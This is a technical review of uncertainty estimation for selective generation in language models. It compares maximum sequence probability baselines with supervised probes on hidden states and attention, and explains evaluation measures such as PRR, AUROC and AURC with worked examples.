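# Supervised uncertainty estimators and simple probability baselines in selective generation

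## Selective generation and how uncertainty scores are measured

Selective generation is the practice of letting a language model withhold an answer when an uncertainty score suggests the answer is probably wrong. There are two main ways to get this score. One is to use the model's own probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation. The other is to collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and fit a separate estimator to the marks. Several groups report that fitted estimators separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the plain probability does, especially on questions unlike their training data, even though the estimators learn from examples of actual failure. Other groups report that fitted estimators perform well. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing exactly what the studies measure.

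*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of refusing to answer to C.-K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for when a classifier should refuse, given separate penalties for errors and refusals. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem as a trade-off between the error rate and the share of cases answered. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied the idea to summarisation and translation and called it "selective generation". In their setting, abstaining could mean hiding the generated text or turning the summary feature off.

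### Answering and abstaining

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the network computes a raw number for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. For every token, each layer of the network also produces a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. The usual baseline that needs no labels is the maximum sequence probability (MSP), the product of the token probabilities in an answer. Supervised estimators mostly work from hidden states, and the small ones are called probes.

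However the risk score is computed, a system can use it to decide whether to answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as a threshold: return the answer if its risk score is at or below τ, otherwise abstain. Coverage is the fraction of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 700 and gets 70 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.70 and its selective risk is 0.10. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. An operator who can tolerate a 5% error rate, for example, picks the loosest threshold that keeps selective risk at or below 5% on a set of questions with known answers.

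A model can avoid all mistakes by refusing every question, so abstention is useful only if it is selective. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to achieve this. One trains the answering model itself to choose between a response and a refusal, and the other keeps that model fixed and adds a separate selector. Comparisons between uncertainty scores take the second approach, so every score sorts the same answers and none can do better merely because its answers were more accurate to begin with.

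### Marking answers

Testing an uncertainty score requires deciding which answers are correct, which is difficult for free text. A correctness function scores an answer by comparing it with a reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) groups the common functions by how they make the comparison. Lexical functions look for shared words. Exact match requires identical strings, while ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Embedding functions such as BERTScore turn both texts into vectors and measure how similar these are. The remaining functions use another language model as a judge. AlignScore is a model trained to estimate how far one text supports another, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a general-purpose model can be prompted to judge whether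 the answer is correct. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tasks for that reason.

Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) considers it unsuitable where many wordings are valid. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that word overlap gives a high mark to an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not". When Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, AlignScore and language models prompted as judges agreed best with the human marks. However, a prompted judge's verdict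 can change with the prompt or from one run to the next.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

With marks in hand, one can ask how well a score sorts. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from the full set of answers, throws out the most uncertain, then the next most uncertain, and tracks the average correctness of what is left. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that converts sentences into graphs of their meaning, gives the steps in full. The area under the resulting curve means little by itself, because an accurate model has a high curve under any score. PRR therefore places the area between two reference points. One is random rejection. The other is an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

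PRR = (area of the score − area of random) / (area of the oracle − area of random)

Suppose an uncertainty score ranks five answers from most to least certain, and their correctness in that order is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The mean correctness of all five is 3/5. Dropping the least certain answer removes an error and raises the mean to 3/4. Dropping the next removes a correct answer and lowers the mean to 2/3.

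| Answers kept | Score (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | Oracle (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Using the averages in place of the areas gives PRR = (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75. A value of 1 means the score matched the oracle, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative value means that rejecting the "uncertain" answers makes the remaining set worse. PRR can fall below −1. In this example, it would be about −1.16 if the score had ranked both wrong answers as the most certain.

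### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The five answers include three correct and two wrong, which makes six correct-wrong pairs. The score ranks five of these pairs in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

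AUROC requires every answer to be labelled right or wrong, so graded correctness scores such as ROUGE-L or AlignScore need a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues criticize the choice of cut-off in the literature as rather arbitrary. Several of the studies that Santilli and colleagues list cut ROUGE-L at 0.5, while others try values from 0.1 to 1.0. PRR can average the graded scores directly, which is one reason it has become common in this field.

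The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) treats it as the whole performance profile of a system that may abstain. For the five answers, risk is 0 at coverages of 0.2 and 0.4, then 0.33, 0.25, and 0.40 at full coverage. Each risk is one minus the corresponding number in the score's column of the table. The average risk, 0.197, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Subtracting the oracle's area of 0.13 leaves an excess of 0.067. When answers are marked only right or wrong, PRR carries the same information, because it equals one minus the ratio of this excess to the gap between the random and oracle areas.

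AUROC and PRR can disagree because they weight errors differently. If one of the wrong answers moves to the top, the order becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Half of the six pairs are then in the right order, so AUROC is 0.5, or chance level, but PRR drops to −0.36. An error at the top stays in the set at every rejection step and lowers every average, most of all when few answers remain. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes this heavy weight on confident errors as a defect of AURC, but that weighting may be what an operator wants if they answer only the safest tenth of questions.

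PRR also depends on how it is computed. *ReDAct* (2026), which uses uncertainty scores to decide when a software agent should hand over a decision, stops the curve at 50% rejection, arguing that heavy rejection inflates quality artificially. For the five answers, counting only the steps that keep five, four or three would cut PRR from 0.75 to 0.39. An earlier version, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), replaces each rejected prediction with a correct one instead of dropping it. That gives 0.67, and for right-or-wrong marks it always equals 2 × AUROC − 1. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) leaves tied answers in their original order, so if the third and fourth answers had equal scores, PRR would be 0.75 or 1 depending on which came first in the file. These choices don't affect comparisons within one study,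 but a PRR of 0.5 in one paper and 0.4 in another may differ only because the papers computed it differently.

If a correctness function makes random errors when marking answers, it pulls every uncertainty score's AUROC towards chance. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and one mark in ten flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Random errors make the comparison less precise, but in a large enough test they don't change the ranking of the methods. A bias shared by the marks and the uncertainty score is a more serious problem. For example, long answers have a low MSP because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, and the usual form of ROUGE-L also tends to give long answers low marks, even when they are correct. A correct but wordy answer is then counted as an error that MSP detected. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias systematically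 skews AUROC, whether or not it is related to length.

### Ranking is not calibration

The measures so far depend only on how a score ranks the answers. Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but an investor who acts only on its predictions at 0.6 will never lose money.

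It follows that stretching or squeezing a score cannot improve its ranking. Any strictly increasing function, squaring a positive score for instance, leaves AUROC exactly where it was, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) sets out formally, and the same goes for PRR and the risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, draw the practical conclusion that at a given coverage an order-preserving recalibration accepts the same answers as before. To gain anything, a method has to reorder them. (Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, is a partial exception: it can reorder examples, though Rabanser and Papernot find the effect small.)

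Ranking measures therefore miss one practical risk, which arises when an operator sets the threshold on one set of questions and applies it to another. If all the scores are higher on the new questions, their order may stay the same while the old threshold lets through far too many answers or hardly any. Phillips and colleagues measure this separately, as the gap between the error rate the operator aimed for and the actual rate.

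### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The performance of an estimator with fitted parameters may depend on how closely the test data resemble its training data. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the dataset that supplied the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses a different dataset or a different task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of possible differences into steps. When the test is TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the in-distribution estimator trains on other TriviaQA questions. The leave-one-out estimator trains on a mixture of datasets that excludes TriviaQA but includes other question-answering datasets. The remaining estimators train on a single other question-answering dataset, then on several datasets from another task such as summarisation, and finally on one dataset from another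 task. The number of training examples is the same at every step.

MSP has no parameters to fit, so its PRR on a given test set is the same whatever data the supervised estimators were trained on. However, "out-of-distribution" sometimes means outside the distribution of the language model's own training data. Ren and colleagues use the term this way. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC articles, so CNN articles are a near shift and online dialogues are a far one. A set of questions can be out-of-distribution for a probe but in-distribution for the language model, or the reverse.

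### Three claims that are easily confused

"Training on labels hurts generalisation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

It can mean that an estimator trained on correctness labels ranks answers worse than a score that uses no labels. This can be tested by computing PRR or AUROC for both kinds of method, such as a probe and MSP, on the same answers. This is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a method, but it is weak evidence about why one does better, because the probe and MSP differ in nearly every way. The probe uses hidden states, while MSP uses token probabilities, and the probe has parameters that can overfit. If the probe does worse, the reason might have little to do with its use of labels.

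A narrower claim is that a probe trained to predict correctness transfers worse than a probe with the same inputs and a target that needs no labels. The usual alternative target is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers to one question vary in meaning and can be computed without a reference answer. Phillips and colleagues train both kinds of probe on the model's internal representation of the question, so only the target differs. If both probes did badly on new data, the inputs or the fitting would be a likelier cause than the labels, even if MSP beat both probes. Conversely, a correctness probe could transfer worse than the semantic-entropy probe and still rank answers better than MSP.

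The last claim is that adding a learned score to a baseline makes the baseline worse. Several published scores combine the two, including the variants in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) that add MSP to a learned score. Testing this claim requires comparing the mixture with the baseline alone, because the learned score's performance on its own does not determine its effect on the mixture. A weak learned score can help if it catches errors that the baseline misses, and a fairly good one can hurt if it has too much weight and moves wrong answers up a ranking that was nearly correct.

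## Maximum softmax probability and its record before large language models

The probability baseline comes from classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. The maximum softmax probability is the largest output of the softmax function across a classifier's K classes, where z is the raw number for each class:

maximum softmax probability = largest value, over all classes k, of exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

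For three classes with raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, with a score of 0.67.

### From one label to a whole answer

A language model makes a choice of this kind at every token, and each choice depends on the input x and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer y with L tokens is therefore a product, which Vashurin and colleagues write as

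P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | y_1, x) × … × P(y_L | y_1, …, y_(L−1), x)

The MSP of an answer y to a prompt x is P(y | x), the product of its token probabilities, and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(y | x). An answer with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an MSP of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. In this example, the logarithms −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693 add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Both versions rank answers identically. The word "maximum" is a little misleading, because MSP is the probability of whatever answer the model produced, and a model that picks the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely whole answer.

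To offset MSP's bias against long answers, many researchers divide the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens. Reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm gives perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × log P(y | x))

Lower perplexity means higher confidence. The three-token answer has a probability of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.41, while a one-token answer with probability 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.67. MSP therefore ranks the one-token answer as more trustworthy, while perplexity ranks the three-token answer higher.

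Neither ranking is right in general. Suppose 19 tokens of a 20-token sentence have probability 0.99 and the other, a date, has probability 0.3. The sentence's perplexity is only 1.07, better than that of a one-token answer with probability 0.9, because averaging dilutes the effect of the doubtful date. Its MSP of 0.25 does reflect the date, but MSP would also give a low score to a long answer made up entirely of fairly safe tokens.

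In the literature, MSP can mean either maximum softmax probability, which is a classifier score, or maximum sequence probability, which is a score for generated text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) use the first meaning, and Vashurin and colleagues use the second. Other papers call the classifier score "softmax response" or "MaxProb". The two scores are the same when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but most evidence on generated text concerns the sequence score. A claim that "MSP is hard to beat" may be based on results from image classifiers and have little bearing on paragraphs of text.

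### Why the probability carries information

Training usually penalizes a classifier by −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the true label. If 70% of the photographs with a certain look show cats and the rest show dogs, a network that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.7 for all of them has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.93 for a network that assigns 0.95. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so training lowers the network's top probability in cases where its prediction would often be wrong. If the match were perfect, the top probability would equal the chance of being right, and no other score computed from the same input could rank predictions better. Real networks don't match the frequencies perfectly, and this argument doesn't guarantee a good match on inputs unlike the training data.

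The same penalty applies to a language model's next-token predictions, but the "true label" is whatever token came next in the training text. The probability therefore reflects how people write as well as what is true.

Researchers often call the baseline "unsupervised", meaning only that the score isn't fitted to labels of whether answers are correct. The underlying model still requires training. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a language model learns from an enormous body of text, often followed by training on human ratings. Comparing MSP with a probe therefore compares a by-product of one very large training run with a small model fitted to perhaps a few thousand labelled answers.

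### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made the maximum softmax probability a standard baseline. They split each test set into right and wrong predictions and measured how well the top probability separated the two. AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 0.87 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). It was 0.82 for film reviews and ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 for news topics and part-of-speech tagging. The probabilities were far too high to take at face value, averaging 0.86 on misclassified digits, but correct predictions scored even higher.

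Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to detect inputs from a different source, and developed a method that did better on this task. They added a component that reconstructed the input, then trained a small module to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. On speech recordings with background noise or in another language, this module raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97, although it had not been trained on any of the test noises.

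That result has little bearing on selective generation, because the module learned to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. The speech network misclassified 29.7% of the clean test data and 30.4% of the distorted data, so rejecting the distorted recordings would have discarded predictions almost as accurate as those that remained. The softmax score barely changed under some of the noise, partly because the noise barely reduced accuracy.

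### Trained selectors for images

Over the next few years, several groups trained image classifiers together with a component for abstaining. SelectiveNet has a separate output, called a selection head, for accepting or rejecting predictions. Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" option to the list of classes. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also uses such an option, and reported an error rate of 1.93% on CIFAR-10 with the least certain 10% of images rejected, compared with 2.89% for an ordinary classifier when images were ranked by its top softmax probability.

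However, the two classifiers differed in accuracy even with no images rejected, with error rates of 6.05% and 6.79%. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) separated the quality of the classifier from the quality of the selector. It took networks trained with a selection head or an abstain option and ranked images by the network's ordinary class scores instead of that extra output. The class scores gave lower error than the trained selectors. The reported gains came from the training, which had produced a classifier that generalised better, so people building a system should keep the improved classifier and drop its selector.

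Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, widened the comparison to methods from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another's. They used six groups of image datasets and several kinds of change in the data, including new subtypes of known classes, image corruption and entirely new classes. Three of the methods train a confidence score. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability the classifier assigned to the true class, Deep Gamblers uses its abstain output as the score, and a method by DeVries and Taylor learns a confidence value alongside the classes. The table gives some results for a conventional image network as AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

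| Score | Wildlife photos: familiar / new sites | Tissue slides: familiar / new hospital | CIFAR-100: familiar / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3 / 69.5 | 10.1 / 143 | 70.2 / 289 |
| ConfidNet | 143 / 144 | 5.04 / 132 | 72.7 / 290 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 / 88.8 | 4.08 / 218 | 89.8 / 311 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 / 100 | 33.8 / 282 | 91.3 / 327 |

All three trained scores did much worse than the softmax score on the wildlife photographs, even on familiar data. Deep Gamblers was the best of the four on familiar tissue slides but fell well behind the softmax score on slides from a new hospital. ConfidNet beat the softmax score on the slides in both conditions, though results on this dataset varied a great deal between training runs. Across the whole study, Jaeger and colleagues found that a softmax score was best or close to best everywhere except on images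 of entirely new classes. Their softmax scores include one averaged over 50 runs of the network with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. On entirely new classes every prediction is wrong, so the task becomes spotting unfamiliar inputs, and other scores often did better.

They also found that many comparisons had accidentally understated the baseline's performance. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a very confident network's top probability can round to exactly 1. With one vision transformer, this happened on 82% of the CIFAR-10 images, so most of the test set had the same confidence score. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network.

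Results were similar for medical images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six datasets and found none that consistently beat softmax at detecting misclassified images.

### A trained calibrator that won

The best early case for training on correctness labels comes from question answering. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. They tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one based on news articles. The top probability worked well on SQuAD questions but was too high on the unfamiliar ones, so the system answered too many of them.

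Kamath and colleagues' remedy was a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether an answer is right. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with only seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD answers marked right or wrong and 1,600 from a second dataset, which was never the unfamiliar one in the test. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the second dataset and the unfamiliar one from a group of five.

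At 80% accuracy, the calibrator let the system answer 56.1% of the questions, compared with 48.2% for the maximum softmax probability. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%. Another experiment tested whether the extra data itself explained the gain by training the question-answering model on it too. Ranking answers by that model's top probability gave 51.8%. A perfect ranking of the original model's answers would have allowed 74.9%.

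Labels therefore helped under a shift in the data, even when they all came from SQuAD. The calibrator probably benefited from receiving the softmax probabilities as inputs, which let it correct the baseline rather than replace it. It probably also benefited from the mixed test set, where any feature that hinted at a question's source dataset was useful. Passage length may well be such a feature. Kamath and colleagues found that averaging 30 dropout runs reached 57.5% coverage without correctness labels. Labels still improved on dropout at a stricter 90% accuracy, where a SQuAD-only calibrator with dropout features answered 34.3% of the questions, against about 30% for dropout alone.

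### The same idea across 17 datasets

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tested whether such gains carry over to other tasks. They used BERT on 17 datasets covering question answering, duplicate detection (whether two sentences mean the same) and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). One of their calibrators was a random forest that used a few simple features, like that of Kamath and colleagues. Another was a second BERT that learned to predict from the entire input text whether the classifier was correct. Both learned only from data like the classifier's training data.

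The table shows AURC in percentage points (lower is better), with familiar data before the slash and the average over unfamiliar datasets after it.

| Classifier trained on | Maximum softmax probability | Random forest | BERT reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.71 / 46.73 | 6.15 / 45.93 | 14.72 / 60.31 |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.78 / 23.34 | 2.57 / 22.47 | 7.02 / 34.74 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.47 / 16.48 | 5.16 / 14.16 | 13.51 / 26.12 |
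| DNLI (inference) | 7.36 / 53.59 | 3.88 / 52.35 | 5.46 / 53.58 |
| QQP (duplicates) | 2.00 / 31.72 | 2.04 / 31.09 | 4.21 / 38.25 |
| MRPC (duplicates) | 6.13 / 40.46 | 6.17 / 39.82 | 13.35 / 39.75 |

Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method beats the baseline consistently and by a considerable margin. This is a fair summary, but the two calibrators performed very differently. The random forest did slightly better than the baseline on unfamiliar data in all six rows, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. The BERT calibrator was much worse in most rows, and on familiar data it roughly doubled the average risk in five of the six.

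Both calibrators learned from correctness labels, so labels alone cannot explain the failure. Varshney and colleagues offer an untested explanation. They suggest that the text representations of correctly and incorrectly handled examples look too similar for a model to separate, while features such as the softmax probabilities provide a usable signal directly. A large model could also have overfitted the limited number of labeled examples.

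On DNLI, the classifier was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment" (the second sentence follows), 91% for "contradiction" and only 76% for "neutral". The random forest calibrator took the predicted label as an input and learned to assign lower confidence to "neutral", which helped nearly halve the risk on familiar data. This rule is useful only as far as the dataset's error pattern carries over, and on unfamiliar data the improvement was just 1.2 points.

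On adversarial datasets, which are built to exploit a model's known weaknesses, the random forest underperformed the baseline in five of the six cases. The paper's main text states that every method did worse on these datasets, but its appendix shows a few small exceptions, including the random forest on question answering.

### Its standing among scores for generated text

MSP is one of many uncertainty scores for text generation that need no correctness labels. Vashurin and colleagues implemented 29 uncertainty scores, a few of which need training data, and compared methods on eleven tasks. They judge that simple scores based on token probabilities often perform as well as methods that need far more computation. P(True), an alternative that needs more computation than MSP, is the probability that a model labels its own answer true when given that answer to evaluate. Vashurin and colleagues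 note earlier evidence that P(True) ranks answers better than MSP in models with at least 70 billion parameters.

More recent results favour methods that measure agreement between repeated answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. The best overall were two scores called Deg and EigV, both computed from the similarity between each pair of several sampled answers to the same question. Deg rates how closely the answers agree, and EigV estimates how many distinct meanings they contain. The ranking of methods changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. MSP is therefore a respectable baseline that takes little compute, but it is not the best method available without labels. A supervised estimator that narrowly beats it may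 still lose to a method that samples several answers.

### Weaknesses of the baseline

MSP measures the probability of one exact string of tokens. If a model gives four wordings of the right answer a probability of 0.2 each, their shared meaning has a total probability of 0.8, but the printed answer has an MSP of only 0.2. A wrong name given as the answer to another question, with a single usual spelling and a probability of 0.5, would rank above it. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Claim-conditioned probability is based on the alternatives the model had for each token and whether they would have changed the meaning of the claim.

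Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. A mistake that is common in the training text can receive a high probability in every wording, and a score built from the model's own probabilities can't correct for it. Correctness labels could provide the missing information about which answers are wrong, which is the main reason to expect a supervised estimator to do better than these scores.

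Long answers are the hardest case for MSP. Stacey and colleagues found that it ranked short answers well but long ones at about chance level. A wrong date affects a few tokens out of perhaps hundreds, so ordinary variation in wording and length can easily outweigh its effect on the score. An early mistake can also make later ones more probable, because the model conditions each token's probability on the preceding text. After naming the wrong author, for example, it may give a high probability to that author's birthplace.

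Perplexity removes much of the effect of length but further reduces the influence of doubtful tokens on the score. Vashurin and colleagues describe a more targeted alternative that splits an answer into claims and multiplies only the probabilities of the tokens in each claim. Like MSP, this method needs little compute. Scores that compare repeated answers are hard to apply to single claims, because a second long answer may not mention the same claim.

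## How supervised estimators are built

A language model's probabilities can't reveal a mistake when the model gives the wrong answer high probability, but an estimator trained on correctness labels might. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a general form of the usual method for turning these labels into an uncertainty score. Designs differ mainly in which features they take from the language model and what they fit to those features.

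### From marked answers to a score

The starting material is a dataset with reference answers, for instance 2,000 trivia questions. The language model answers every question, and a correctness function compares each answer y with its reference y_true and gives it a mark s(y, y_true) between 0 and 1. The builder then runs the model over each prompt x together with its answer y and records a list of numbers, the features, that might indicate an error. Finally, a small model g learns to predict the marks from the features:

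g(x, y) ≈ E[s(y, y_true) | x, y]

The right-hand side is the expected mark for this answer to this prompt. It is an expectation because a question may have more than one acceptable reference. The language model's weights never change. For a new question, the model generates an answer, software extracts the same features, and g predicts a mark without a reference. Reversing the sign of the prediction gives an uncertainty score.

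This basic procedure uses labels only as the targets that g learns to predict, so g also learns the quirks of the correctness function that produced them. For question answering, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-1 score, a measure of shared words, was at least 0.3, so strictly speaking their estimators learned to predict word overlap.

The features can come from several points in the model's computation, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) puts in order. Attention heads, which let a token draw information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward networks that follow them update the hidden state. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, and these determine how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Information can be lost along this path but not gained, so the full set of hidden states contains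 everything that MSP uses. A single hidden state, or an average of many, may not, and a small model fitted to a few thousand marks may fail to find the relevant information even when it is present.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use a language model's hidden states to estimate uncertainty. No other score can improve on a perfectly trained classifier's probabilities, but this guarantee doesn't cover language models, because they are trained to predict the next token, not whether an answer is correct. Their hidden states may hold information about errors that their output probabilities lack. Using that information could improve uncertainty estimates, though the theory doesn't establish by how much.

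The features can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer, since any open model can process the question and answer as text. Liu and colleagues therefore also built estimators for a model whose internals they treated as inaccessible, using the hidden states of a second model.

### SAPLMA: a small network on hidden states

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to continue it well. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that people used to believe this, while a true sentence calls for a different continuation.

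Azaria and Mitchell's network takes as input the hidden state from one layer of the language model, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the two models they used. The input passes through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and a final unit outputs a probability that the statement is true. The network has about 1.1 million weights, nearly all of them in its first layer. They trained it for five passes over the data and did not tune its settings.

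The researchers trained on sentences labeled true or false, rather than on the model's own answers. They built most of the 6,084 training sentences from tables of facts. A true sentence used one row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one substituted a value from another row. The sentences covered six topics, and each test used a topic absent from training. With the OPT-6.7b model, the 20th of 32 layers gave the best average accuracy, 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing. An identical network trained on sentence vectors from BERT reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences can't account for much of the result.

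Later studies of selective generation keep the network but train it on scored answers instead. For example, Stacey and colleagues average the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and use the answer's AlignScore as the target. In recent papers, results for "SAPLMA" usually come from a version like this, which predicts the quality of an answer rather than the truth of a prepared sentence.

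### Estimators that use attention

At each step, an attention head distributes weights that add up to one over the tokens so far. Lookback Lens, introduced by Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, uses these weights to detect when a summary or answer departs from a supplied text. The idea is that a model is more likely to invent details when it attends mostly to its own output. For each head, with N tokens of context and t − 1 tokens generated so far:

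A(context) = (total attention on the context) / N

A(new) = (total attention on the generated tokens) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

The ratio compares average attention per token, so it can be low even when most of a head's attention goes to the context. If a head puts 80% of its attention on a 400-token article and 20% on 20 generated tokens, the averages are 0.002 and 0.01, and the ratio is 0.17.

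LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, which give 1,024 ratios for each token. Lookback Lens averages each head's ratios over a stretch of text and feeds the averages to a logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum to a probability that the stretch is factual. GPT-4o provided the labels by marking the invented passages in 1,000 summaries and 2,655 answers. In a check of 70 summaries, its marks agreed with human judgments 97% of the time.

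On familiar data, these simple features can perform worse than hidden states. When Chuang and colleagues scored text in windows of eight tokens, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.87 on question answering and 0.85 on summarisation, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for a classifier on hidden states from the 28th layer. When trained on one of these tasks and tested on the other, Lookback Lens did better, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with between 0.58 and 0.59 for the hidden-state classifier.

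Uhead, from *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), is an add-on module that takes attention weights and token probabilities as inputs. Its trained part is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, with one or two layers in the versions that Stacey and colleagues tested. Because the transformer processes the tokens as a sequence, it can learn how evidence at one token bears on another, which a weighted sum of averages can't do. Uhead originally produced a score for each claim in a longer answer. An automatic pipeline supplies the labels by marking hallucinated claims, which allowed the developers to release ready-trained modules for the Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. Users of these modules need no labelled answers of their own, but they still depend on how well the developers' prompts and labels match the new use.

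*Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva et al., 2025) tries to correct for the way an early mistake can make later ones look probable. Suppose a model names an author with a 60% chance of being right and then gives a birthplace. The birthplace has a 95% chance of being right if the author is right, and a 5% chance otherwise. Its overall chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, but the model's own probability for those tokens may well be close to 0.95.

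Their method learns this dependence from examples. For each token, a regression model computes an uncertainty score from the attention weights, the token's probability and the scores of earlier tokens. Uncertainty about the author's name can then carry over to the birthplace. Training has two stages, presumably because the inputs include the estimator's own earlier scores, which don't exist until a first version has been fitted. The token scores then have to be combined into one score for the answer, for instance by averaging.

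### Classifiers that see only the question

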